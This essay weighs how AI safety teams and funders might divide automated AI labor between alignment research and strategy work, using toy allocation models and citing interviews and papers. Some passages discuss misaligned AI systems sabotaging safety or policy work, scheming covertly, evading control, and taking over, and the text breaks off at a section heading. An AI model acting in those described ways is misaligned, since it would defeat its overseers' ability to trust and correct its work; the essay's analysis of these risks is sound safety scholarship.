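# Dividing automated labor between alignment research and strategy work

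## The choice and who faces it

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do research, and people who want AI to be safe have to decide which safety research those systems should do. For example, a company's safety team might have 200 AI agents, which are AI models that work through multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, for the next three months. The team could have them run alignment experiments, which test ways of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Agents assigned to these experiments would be unavailable for strategy work, such as forecasting how soon rival companies will build dangerous systems and drafting an agreement under which all the companies would slow down.

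Charitable funders face the same choice. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of the foundation's grant money went to salaries for research, policy analysis, advocacy and similar work. She thought that in a few years most of it might instead buy AI labor for a similar mix of activities. Keeping the mix similar may not make sense, since AI systems are much better at some of these jobs than at others.

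### What automated labor consists of

Automated labor is research or analysis that AI systems do. How much of it a team has depends on its chips, the models it may use, the people who check the output, and calendar time. Alignment research and strategy work compete strongly for some of these resources and very little for others.

Chips are the clearest case. Safety compute is the computing capacity that a developer or funder sets aside for making AI safer, rather than for serving customers or building stronger models. Developers disclose little about its size. Every agent uses some of it, but experiments tend to use more than forecasts do, because an experiment often involves training or running other models, while a forecasting agent mostly reads and writes. Taking ten agents off experiments may therefore free enough chips for more than ten forecasting agents.

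Access to the best model depends on permission. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During that period, its staff may not use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable, but they may use it for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to run internally. Alignment research plainly qualifies as safety research under such a rule, but a forecast of what competitors will do, or a draft treaty, qualifies only if someone decides that it does.

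Human checking is less visible in a budget than chips, but it can matter more. In an invented example, each of the 200 agents finishes one alignment result a week, and six researchers can each check two results a day. Over 13 weeks (about 60 working days), the agents produce 2,600 results and the researchers check 720, which is the output of about 55 agents. The team could move the other 145 to strategy work and still check as many alignment results, though it would lose the chance to pick the most promising 720 from a larger pile. Where good automatic tests exist, the team could check more. Strategy work has a separate limit, because the people able to judge a draft treaty are mostly different people. In the dilemma Cotra describes, checking everything slows the work down, and not checking gives the AI systems the power to take over.

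Calendar time limits both kinds of work, but they don't compete for it. On the research side, Cotra gives the example of a deep theoretical problem that takes several leaps of insight. A hundred AI systems can look for the first insight in parallel, but none can start on the second until one of them finds the first. On the strategy side, AI systems might work out which agreement would benefit both the United States and China, but officials from the two countries would still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. The two kinds of work compete instead for chips and, in a small organisation, for the attention of the few senior people whose judgment both need.

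### Alignment research and strategy work

Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. An agent assigned to it might train a small model to conceal a bad habit, then test whether a monitoring method uncovers it. It might build a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags dangerous conversations. Cotra's interviewer already called this technique pretty standard practice in 2025. The agent might also measure whether training a model out of misbehaviour removes the misbehaviour or only teaches the model to hide it. Or it might draft a safety case, a structured argument from all the available evidence that a given system is safe to use in a given way. Experiments can settle many of the questions in the first three tasks, but somebody has to read a safety case and decide whether its argument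 holds.

Strategy work is forecasting, policy analysis, negotiation support and planning that help people decide and agree on what to do about AI. An agent might estimate, with probabilities, how many months remain before models can carry out a particular kind of attack. It might draft an agreement between developers or governments, including a way for each party to check that the others comply. Cotra also mentions searching a very large number of possible policies for ones that many people would accept. An agent could write a company's plan for responding to a warning sign, stating which measurement would trigger the plan and which staff and chips would then move to safety work.

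Some work is both alignment research and strategy work. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research takes technical skill and access to internal data, but its main use is to help companies and governments judge how much time they have. An organisation reporting how it divides its agents would have to decide where to count such work, and that decision could change the reported split considerably.

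### Crunch time

The choice becomes more pressing as AI systems take over more of AI research. Cotra uses "crunch time" for the period from when AI systems have fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading company or companies until AI is too powerful to control. She thinks it could last about a year or less, because each generation of models would help build the next one faster than human researchers could. Progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. This is her judgment about a feedback process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. Given a clear warning, she would favour stretching the transition to ten or twenty years.

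Crunch time is when the most AI labor is available and the least time is left to use it. Cotra's plan is to redirect as much of that labor as possible from making AI stronger to protecting people from what comes next. The plan needs a period when AI systems are already very useful for safety but not yet uncontrollable, and people must be able to tell that they are in it. It fails if AI capabilities jump within days or weeks. It also fails if the AI systems of that period are very good at AI research but poor at everything else, which is a particular worry for strategy work. But Cotra points out that systems good at AI research could work on filling gaps in their successors' skills, such as negotiation and policy design.

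In late 2026, crunch time seems to be approaching but not to have started. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (80,000 Hours) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's best estimate is that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), with roughly 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Human researchers still control the process and use AI mostly as an assistant, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express). On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this determination on "what we expect from future models" more than on anything observed in current ones.

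These figures deserve some caution because they cover one company and only easily measured tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Doubling the pace is also far from full automation. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default rise further.

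### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has a simple picture of where the two kinds of work fit. He calls the most powerful system a developer has built its capability frontier, and the levels of capability it knows how to make safe its safety range. The developer avoids trouble as long as the frontier stays within the safety range, and it has to keep it there at every step up to superintelligence.

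AI labor affects both quantities. In the capability feedback loop, stronger AI systems speed up the research that produces still stronger ones, so the frontier advances faster and faster. In the safety feedback loop, stronger AI systems help keep people safe. Carlsmith counts alignment research as a key part of this second loop. He also includes risk evaluation, coordination between the parties, and governance. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

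Alignment research mostly serves the first of those aims, since it raises the safety range. Strategy work mostly serves the second. A toy calculation shows how one can substitute for the other. Suppose the safety range starts 6 units above the frontier and rises by 3 units a month, while the frontier rises by 4. The frontier overtakes the safety range after 6 months. If better alignment research makes the safety range rise by 3.5 units a month, the developer has 12 months. The developer also has 12 months if an agreement slows the frontier to 3.5 units a month and alignment research goes on as before.

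Real cases will be less symmetrical. An agreement that slows the frontier gains time, but the time helps little unless somebody uses it to raise the safety range. Cotra makes the related point that the purpose of a pause is to have AI systems do protective work. The two loops also differ in how they sustain themselves. Capability research produces a better researcher for the next round almost by definition. An alignment result feeds back less directly, by letting people rely on AI output they would otherwise have to check or discard. A forecast or an agreement feeds back only if somebody acts on it.

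### Two views of the split

The alignment-first view is that most safety compute should go to alignment research because alignment is the binding constraint, meaning that progress on it would improve the outcome more than progress on anything else. One argument for this view is that alignment is, in Cotra's words, "sort of the foundation of everything else". A misaligned AI system would have reason to do poor work on any project that made people harder to deceive or overpower, so its policy advice would be no safer to rely on than its alignment research. Cotra also notes that much safety research resembles ordinary machine learning work, which is what current systems do best, and that the safety researchers she knows already get big speed-ups from AI.

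The strategy-first view gives strategy work a large or early share because strategy work decides whether anyone uses alignment results. Cotra does not advocate this view, but she illustrates it best. When 80,000 Hours asked her why the companies' plan to use AI for safety might fail, her main answer was that they would not carry it out. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable human workers, under heavy pressure from competitors, might put only 100 of them on safety. Making those 100 somewhat better at alignment would leave the other 99,900 working on other things. Changing the ratio takes a commitment, a law or an agreement, and the people who would have to adopt such ideas need years to become familiar with them.

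Many people hold parts of both views, including Cotra and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for strong technical methods for shaping the behaviour of AI, and for governments and industry to govern the pace of development and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic has acted on both fronts. Mynavi News reports that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work.

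Hardly anyone has published a ratio for dividing AI labor between alignment research and strategy work. Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, noted in late 2025 that no major developer had committed to a figure for how much AI labor it would redirect to safety during crunch time. That figure is broader and easier to set than the split between alignment and strategy within the safety share. Part of the difficulty is defining the categories. Asked about a law requiring companies to spend half their compute on safety, Cotra wondered what would count as safety research and who would go from team to team finding out. A rule that also divided the safety half between alignment and strategy would need auditors who could tell a risk forecast from a capability evaluation.

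## What it means for one kind of work to be the binding constraint

The alignment-first view rests on the claim that alignment is the binding constraint. Economists call a limit binding when loosening it slightly would improve the outcome. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applies the idea to developing countries whose governments have the political strength for only a few reforms. It advises such a government to estimate how much it would gain by slightly easing each obstacle to growth, and to start where the gain is largest, which may not be at the largest obstacle. For example, a country with a very high tax on foreign borrowing may gain almost nothing from removing it if its firms have few investments they want to finance.

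The binding constraint is the kind of work where a little more automated labor would add the most, given the present allocation, so it can differ from the most important problem. Alignment may well be the most important problem in AI safety, since a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could undo every other achievement. But if the next step in alignment is a theoretical insight that a hundred agents are already looking for, another hundred may add very little.

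The binding constraint also needn't be the step most likely to fail. Suppose a treaty between the United States and China has a 5% chance of success and alignment has a 60% chance. If the treaty depends on whether the two heads of state agree to meet, and nothing the agents write affects that, extra strategy labor won't raise the 5%.

Three simple models make these differences precise using two quantities. A is the chance that a working alignment method exists in time, and U is the chance that the developers who need such a method are willing to use it. Alignment research raises A and strategy work raises U. A unit of labor could be one agent working for a month. All the numbers are illustrative.

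### A strict bottleneck

In the bottleneck model, the chance of success is the smaller of the two chances:

success = min(A, U)

This is exactly right if the less likely event never happens without the more likely one. For example, developers might be willing to use an alignment method only in worlds where the field is competent enough to have found one.

Suppose A starts at 50% and U at 30%, a team has 100 units of labor, and each unit raises either A or U by half a percentage point. At first, alignment labor doesn't help, because success stays at 30% however high A goes. So the first 40 units go to strategy, raising U to 50%. After that the team has to raise both together, so it divides the remaining 60 units equally and both reach 65%. Strategy gets 70 units in total and alignment gets 30. If the starting values were swapped, alignment would get 70 units and strategy 30.

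The best division of labor depends heavily on the starting levels and also on productivity, though the effect of productivity may be unexpected. Suppose AI systems are twice as good at strategy work, so that each unit of labor raises U by a full point. The team then closes the gap with 20 units. To keep A and U rising together, it divides the other 80 into about 53 for alignment and 27 for strategy. Strategy's total falls from 70 units to 47. Under a strict bottleneck, higher productivity in one kind of work is a reason to spend less labor on it, because less labor is enough.

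### Multiplying the two chances

If A and U are independent of each other, the chance of success is their product:

success = A × U

The model also has to specify how labor raises each chance. A common choice is a power law. Let x be the units that go to alignment and y the units that go to strategy, with x + y equal to a fixed total L:

A = k × x^a

U = m × y^b

The constants *k* and *m* reflect how tractable each problem is overall. The exponents *a* and *b* are elasticities, so 1% more alignment labor raises *A* by about *a*%. Both exponents are below 1, so each additional unit of labor adds less than the one before.

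To find the best split, take the logarithm of success, which is largest wherever success is largest:

ln(success) = ln k + ln m + a ln x + b ln(L − x)

Moving one unit from strategy to alignment changes this by a/x − b/(L − x). At the best split the change is zero, so a/x = b/(L − x), and solving for x gives

x / L = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the best alignment share is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

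The constants k and m have dropped out, so the best split does not depend on which chance starts lower. Suppose that at the 75/25 split A is 80% and U is 20%. One more unit of alignment labor is a 1.3% increase, which raises A by 0.4% of its value. One more unit of strategy labor is a 4% increase, which raises U by 0.4% of its value, so either unit improves the chance of success equally. A team that moved labor to strategy because it saw developers refuse to use the method four times out of five would lower its chance of success.

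The table shows how much a team loses by choosing a different split when 75% is best.

| Alignment share of labor | Chance of success, relative to the best split |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 79% |

Any alignment share between 50% and 90% leaves the team with about 95% or more of its best possible chance of success, so in this model the choice between 70% and 80% matters little. Extreme splits reduce that chance much more.

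The bigger risk is being wrong about a and b, which nobody has measured for either kind of work. Cook and Corlouer (2022) published guesses for something similar in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They modelled a charitable funder that spends on research and on influence over AI developers, with the aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, go well. Cook guessed that research progress rises with spending to the power 0.3, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.6, and that influence rises with spending to the power 0.2, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.5. He wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each of the model's inputs and sometimes no more.

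These exponents describe money and human work, so they are only rough stand-ins for a and b. Under the central guesses, the best share of labor for alignment is 60%, but the ends of the intervals put it anywhere from 17% to 86%. A team that chose 75% when 17% was right would lose about a third of its attainable chance of success.

Researchers have measured elasticities in other fields. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* reports that for each 1% of extra funding, highly successful researchers at a top American institution published about 0.33% more papers, while the papers' quality fell by 0.11%. The first figure happens to be close to Cook's guess of 0.3. But the number of papers is a poor proxy for the chance that an alignment method works, especially if quality falls as the number rises.

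### Where the product model breaks down

The power law fails when either chance gets close to 1. If A is already 90%, doubling alignment labor would multiply it by 2^0.3, or 1.23, and give a probability of 111%. A more realistic curve flattens out, with each unit of alignment labor removing the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. The elasticity is then about 0.69 when A is 50%, 0.26 when A is 90% and 0.05 when A is 99%, so starting levels matter again. Suppose A and U both follow this curve and labor is split evenly between the two kinds of work. If A is 90% and U is 50%, one more unit of strategy work is worth 2.7 times as much as one more unit of alignment research.

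Another weakness is that the product model treats A and U as separate, when progress on alignment could easily affect whether developers act on it. A test that showed plainly that a system was deceiving its developers would help to persuade a reluctant company. One way to include this is to let U depend on A as well as on strategy labor:

U = m × y^b × A^c

Success is then proportional to x^(a(1 + c)) × y^b, and the best alignment share becomes a(1 + c) / (a(1 + c) + b). With c = 0.5, the share rises from 75% to 82%.

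The effect could also go the other way, making c negative. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless companies ignore the methods and take the lead. Better methods would then make it less likely that the leading company uses them. With c = −0.5, the alignment share falls to 60%. If c is below −1, more alignment research lowers the chance of success, and the best alignment share in the model is zero.

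The argument holds only if safety methods slow down the companies that adopt them. Some methods do, such as long evaluations before release, but others could speed a company up. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it easier to sell. The sign of c probably differs between alignment projects, and nobody has measured it.

Hausmann and colleagues faced a similar problem with economic reforms, because removing one distortion can make another worse. For example, a country might cut a tariff on an intermediate good while still protecting the industry that uses it. The cut makes that industry more profitable and draws still more resources into it, which can leave the country poorer. Economists can rarely estimate such interactions in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues recommended ranking reforms by their direct effects and choosing those with effects large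 enough to outweigh most unforeseen interactions.

### Work that people already do

In the product model, U is zero if the team does no strategy work, because the power law starts from nothing. In reality people already do both kinds of work, and the model can include this as a starting stock. Suppose existing human work amounts to 60 units of alignment research and 4 units of strategy work:

A = k × (60 + x)^0.3

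U = m × (4 + y)^0.1

The 75% rule now applies to human and automated labor together. With 100 automated units, the total is 164 units, so 123 should go to alignment and 41 to strategy. Subtracting the human work leaves 63 automated units for alignment and 37 for strategy.

The first 16 automated units all go to strategy, even though alignment has three times the elasticity. At the start, an extra unit of alignment labor improves success by about 0.3/60, or 0.5%, while an extra unit of strategy labor improves it by about 0.1/4, or 2.5%. Strategy remains the better use until its total reaches 20 units, a third of alignment's 60. Beyond that point, the team adds three alignment units for every strategy unit. With 1,000 automated units, 74% go to alignment, and the starting stocks hardly affect the split.

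This is a version of the argument for working on neglected problems, which is that a field with few people in it still has its easiest useful work left to do. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gave it a general form. If the problems in a field vary enormously in difficulty, and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, then each doubling of resources produces about the same benefit, so the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to what the field already has. As evidence, Cotton-Barratt noted that new drug approvals in the United States had risen roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. He thought the law should also apply to lobbying for a range of related policies, so it could cover strategy work as well as research.

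Some of the conditions are doubtful for AI safety. The argument works best when no single discovery dwarfs all the others, as Cotton-Barratt noted, and a method for aligning superintelligent systems might be such a discovery. But he had argued earlier that even a single problem of unknown difficulty gives roughly logarithmic returns in expectation. The law is also less reliable for young fields. He cited one study, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, in which the number of first-rate contributors to a new field grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. Square-root returns would reduce the advantage of working in the more neglected field. If one field has 60 units and another has 4, and returns are otherwise equal, the next unit is 15 times as valuable in the smaller field under logarithmic returns, but only about 4 times as valuable under square-root returns.

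However, the essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the general point that diminishing returns don't guarantee that the smaller field should get the next unit of labor. In the example above, if b were 0.01 rather than 0.1, the first strategy unit would improve success by 0.25% and the first alignment unit by 0.5%. The alignment unit would be the better choice even though alignment already had 15 times as much labor. Strategy work might have an elasticity that low if most of it produced memos that nobody read.

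It's also unclear how neglected strategy work is. Cook and Corlouer estimated that, by 2022, funders concerned about AI risk had spent $198 million on research and $167 million on influence, based on a very rough classification of one large funder's grants. Dividing the 64 units of human work in that proportion gives about 35 to alignment and 29 to strategy. The first automated units would then go to alignment, which would end up with 88 of the 100. But their influence category includes personal connections and community building, so it isn't the same as forecasting or treaty design. Nobody has counted the labor that goes into strategy work itself.

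The starting stock may also shrink in response to new work. In *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, companies decide how much safety work to do partly by looking at warning signs. If a charity funds research that makes those signs less visible, the companies do less themselves. Suppose every two units of automated alignment labor displace one unit that companies would have supplied, while strategy labor displaces nothing. The best allocation to alignment in the example then falls from 63 units to 48. According to the essay, this problem doesn't apply to work that has little effect on warning signs, such as research on verifying treaties and ambitious attempts to solve alignment. So the argument counts more against routine fixes to current models than against alignment research in general.

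### Strategy work that enlarges the pool

The bottleneck and product models treat the total amount of labor as fixed, but strategy work could change it. For example, a forecast could convince a company to move more chips to safety. The pool model leaves out U and calculates only how much alignment labor the team ends up with.

A team has 100 units. It could put all of them into alignment. Or it could put 10 into strategy work that has a probability p of doubling the pool, in which case another 100 units arrive and all of them go to alignment. The team then has 190 alignment units if the strategy work succeeds and 90 if it fails:

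expected alignment labor = (1 − p) × 90 + p × 190 = 90 + 100p

This equals the original 100 when p = 10%. If p is higher, the team gets more alignment research on average by doing some strategy work first.

Diminishing returns raise the threshold. Suppose that the value of alignment labor is proportional to its logarithm, as in Cotton-Barratt's law. The team breaks even when

(1 − p) × ln 90 + p × ln 190 = ln 100

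Rearranging gives

p = (ln 100 − ln 90) / (ln 190 − ln 90) = 0.105 / 0.747 ≈ 14%

The threshold rises because each unit the team might gain is worth less than each of the 10 it gives up. Without diminishing returns, the threshold is the number of units the team gives up divided by the number it might gain. In that case, if strategy work could add only 25 units rather than 100, giving up 10 units would require a 40% chance of success.

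Here p is the probability that the strategy work causes the pool to double. A company might have doubled its safety compute anyway, perhaps after an accident. If the chance of doubling was already 30%, the 10 units have to raise it to 40% to break even on expected labor. Of the unmeasured quantities, p is the hardest to estimate, because a decision to expand safety work usually has several causes and happens too rarely for anyone to calculate a success rate.

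A small pool of labor is easier to double than a large one. In Cotra's imagined company, where 100 of 100,000 AI workers do safety research, doubling the pool takes 0.1% of the company's labor. A company that already spent half its labor on safety could double the pool only by giving up everything else. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes influencing how labor is divided by building support among the people who will allocate compute, so that the most useful safety applications are among the first to get large amounts of automated research.

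More time increases the pool of automated labor, just as more agents do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if racing makes developers advance twice as fast, AI systems at each level of capability have half as long to do safety research before stronger systems replace them. An agreement that prevented such a race would double the labor available at each level with the same number of chips.

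Adding agents and adding months both enlarge the pool, but they differ in value if people have to check the work. In the earlier example of 200 agents and six researchers, the researchers could check the output of only about 55 agents. Doubling the agents would give them more output to choose from but no more time to check it, while doubling the months would let them check twice as much. Under the pool model, strategy work that gains time is therefore worth more to such a team than strategy work that gains compute.

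### Published models with a term for strategy

Published models that give strategy work its own term are rare. Cook and Corlouer's is the closest. Their funder builds up a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I, and the two together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives:

preparedness = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets how important research is compared with influence, and ρ sets how easily one can substitute for the other. As ρ goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches a strict bottleneck. At ρ = 0 it becomes a product of powers, like the product model. At ρ = 1 the two are perfect substitutes, so enough research can make up for having no influence. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

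The value of ρ determines how the best split changes when one kind of work becomes more productive. In the bottleneck model, the more productive kind needs less labor. In the product model, a uniform improvement changes only k or m, so the best split stays the same. With ρ above 0, the more productive kind should get more labor. Evidence that AI systems are better at alignment research than at strategy work could therefore support a larger or a smaller alignment share, depending on ρ, which nobody has measured either.

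In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best way to divide spending between research and influence depends heavily on how well one can substitute for the other. With their preferred inputs, the best plan spends roughly half on each, at all three difficulty levels and for all three AGI dates. If the two are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper in their model because it loses value more slowly and has less steeply diminishing returns. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend heavily on influence, because under their inputs the funder starts with too little of it. They caution that the even split could easily change with different assumptions about returns.

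In their model, success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, steepest in the middle. Each extra unit of preparedness adds more than the last until that steepest part, and returns diminish only after it. Where preparedness is very low, a funder with little money therefore does better to save until it can reach the steep part.

Their model also leaves out the pool model's mechanism, because influence can't delay AGI in their model. They acknowledged this limitation and expected that including the mechanism would raise the share for influence, but they thought funders had too little power to delay AGI for it to change the results much, at least if AGI was coming soon. They made that judgment in 2022, when no leading developer was publicly proposing to slow down.

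A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimates the value of better forecasts by comparing a funder that is nearly certain of the wrong AGI date with one that learns the right date and changes its spending. Switching from a medium timeline to a short one raised the modelled value of the funder's plan by 40%, and switching from short to medium raised it by 20%. These gains are large, but they would be smaller for a funder that already takes both dates seriously, and they depend on the same guessed inputs.

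Newer models of AI development mostly study the choice between speed and safety, rather than the choice between alignment research and strategy work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents one such model and surveys others in which competition shifts resources from safety to speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms decide how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate that neither controls. The threshold could stand for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. The model can show when firms will slow down to let safety catch up, but it doesn't let anyone assign labor to raising the threshold. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) lets safety compute reduce risk, but divides compute only among capability research, safety research and customers.

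Carlsmith's safety feedback loop in *AI for AI safety* includes the missing categories, grouped as safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, but gives no numbers for them. Safety progress is roughly A. Restraint would work partly through U and partly by enlarging the pool. Risk forecasting would improve the choice between safety progress and restraint, as in Cook's follow-up. A model of the whole split between alignment and strategy work would therefore need to give strategy work at least three separate effects.

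## The argument for putting alignment research first

Nobody has measured the inputs to these models, so people who favour alignment research have to argue from the nature of the work. No single author seems to have published the whole argument, but several researchers have published parts of it. Put together, it has four premises:

1. An AI system that may be misaligned could do bad work on any task, so people have to be able to trust it before they rely on it for anything else.
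2. Agreements between companies or governments cannot supply a missing alignment method, and a pause during which nobody finds one only delays the problem.
3. An alignment failure in a very capable system may be permanent, whereas people can repair many strategic mistakes.
4. Much alignment research resembles machine-learning research, which AI systems already do well, so AI labor produces more progress there than in strategy work.

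### Trust before other uses

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to Cotra that alignment might be the worst use of untrusted AI labor, because people would be asking a system that may be working against them to fix itself. He found it easier to see how AI could help with other problems, such as countermeasures against new weapons. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a misaligned system that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence. She added that it would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, because those people might notice that it is misaligned.

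Cotra's point makes every use of such a system suspect, so it supports starting with alignment only if people can check some alignment results without trusting the system that produced them, and those results make the system's other work easier to trust. If AI systems could sabotage every project equally well without anyone noticing, more alignment labor would only produce more unreliable alignment results.

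Some alignment results seem to meet the first condition. Suppose an agent writes a tool for detecting deception, and researchers test it on a small model they have trained to deceive. Because they planted the deception, they will notice if the tool misses it, however persuasive the agent's report is. The second condition is harder to meet, because the tool would have to work on the agent itself before the researchers could rely more on the treaty analysis the agent writes next.

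In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith argues that conceptual alignment research is harder to evaluate than experiments, because the main way to test it is for people to think about it. He suggests that automated researchers could first do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation methods, including ways of detecting AI systems with hidden goals. People could then use the better methods to check the conceptual research. Some of those methods might also help them check policy analysis, which would be a good reason to do this experimental work before most strategy work.

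Checking can fail even when no system is attempting sabotage. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely put a very capable system where it could do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. These judgments are hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning that they lack clear success criteria and that people make systematic errors when judging them. Training agents to win human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

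Combining results is another hard-to-supervise task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing its own objective). Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability of scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, there may be a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%, a hundred times higher.

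A defender of alignment-first can reply that strategy work has the same problem. A forecast of how a rival government will react to a treaty has no clear success criteria until the government reacts, and agents trained to win approval would learn to write persuasive memos. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that, in the early stages of automation, people will still make most of the important judgments while agents write code and run experiments. This division of labor could work for a while, though it would be limited by how much time people have to check the agents' work.

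It may also be possible to use AI systems without trusting them. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which restrict and monitor systems that may be misaligned, can get useful work from early systems that are not yet superintelligent. A team could then use these systems for biodefence or policy analysis before anyone solves alignment. This weakens the claim that trust must come first, at least for a while, but control would still require technical safety research.

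### What coordination cannot supply

The earlier example of a safety range that starts 6 units above the capability frontier illustrates the premise that coordination can't replace an alignment method. If alignment research makes no progress, a frontier that rises by 4 units a month overtakes the safety range in six weeks. An agreement that halves the frontier's speed delays this to three months. Only a complete and permanent stop would prevent it. Cotra similarly says that if misaligned AI systems refused to help with safety, slowing down would still leave people in a bad position because they would have to do the work on their own.

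But even when an alignment method exists, companies may need coordination to be able to use it. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper on automated alignment and a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, made this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. He thinks the training methods that keep AI aligned may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 10. Companies in an all-out race would find it hard to use them, so even a little pressure from governments could be enough to get them adopted.

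Suppose a training run normally takes three months. A safe method that takes twice as long would add three months, so a company with a three-month lead could use it without falling behind. A method that takes ten times as long would add 27 months, so the same company could use it only if an agreement held its rivals back for about two years. Alignment research that cut the slowdown from tenfold to twofold would make that agreement unnecessary for the company. An agreement still can't supply a safe method, but that doesn't show that a method is what companies lack.

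Another objection is that alignment may be impossible. A commenter on Leopold Aschenbrenner's post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argued that alignment is just promising enough to encourage companies to race ahead without making them any safer. On this view, people should put far more effort into slowing AI down, and a delay is valuable even if nobody finds a way to align AI. But the commenter mainly doubted that AI could be aligned with the values of all humans and animals, and making a system do what its developers and users intend should be easier.

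Alignment research may also be the best way to find out whether alignment is possible. Irving wants researchers to celebrate finding an obstacle as much as succeeding, partly because an obstacle could show that companies need to pause. In that case alignment research would also help with strategy, by giving negotiators evidence that they could not get from a forecast.

### Failures that people cannot undo

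Irving argues that alignment mistakes may be irreversible by comparing alignment with capability research. When capability researchers make a mistake, they get a weak model, and they eventually notice and fix it. He gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which at one stage seemed superhuman when it played earlier versions of itself. A person then beat it easily, and the team corrected the problem. If alignment researchers make a mistake with a superintelligent system, the system could take over before anyone corrects the mistake. Reed (2026), who interviewed Irving, summarises this as a difference between failures that let developers try again and failures that may not.

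To show how much this matters, Irving imagines that capability research and alignment research each fail 20% of the time. Suppose a developer has to get through five generations of very capable systems, and the failures are independent. If the developer can retry after a capability failure, it needs about six attempts on average instead of five. If each alignment failure is permanent, the chance of getting through all five generations is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

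However, the premise supports the alignment-first view only as a comparison between alignment and strategy. Many strategic mistakes can be repaired, since forecasters can update a bad forecast and governments can renegotiate a weak agreement, but others may not be repairable. Wiblin's list of problems that powerful AI could create includes a war between the United States and China, a seizure of power by the people who operate AI systems, and a society locked into one set of values. Cotra agreed that such problems seem real, and described how a company with a large lead might keep its best systems secret and build superintelligence that gave it as much power as a nation-state.

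Alignment wouldn't prevent a seizure of power and could make one easier. Alignment research tries to produce AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend, and someone attempting a coup would want such systems. Some failures in both alignment research and strategy work may be permanent, so the premise doesn't hold for either category as a whole.

A defender could reply that even very bad strategic mistakes leave people with some chance of recovery. Countries have rebuilt after wars, and dictatorships have fallen, but a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct anything. This reply is more convincing for war than for a seizure of power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could turn against them, but a ruler with loyal AI systems might not.

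Strategy can also affect whether an alignment failure becomes permanent. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between researchers who know they have not found an alignment method and researchers who wrongly believe they have. In the first case, a catastrophe happens only if someone deploys the system anyway, so agreements and company policies matter a great deal. In the second, nobody sees a reason to hold back, so the main protection is better evidence about the system. The risk of permanent failure is therefore a stronger argument for research on detecting misalignment than for alignment research in general.

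### How much progress AI labor buys

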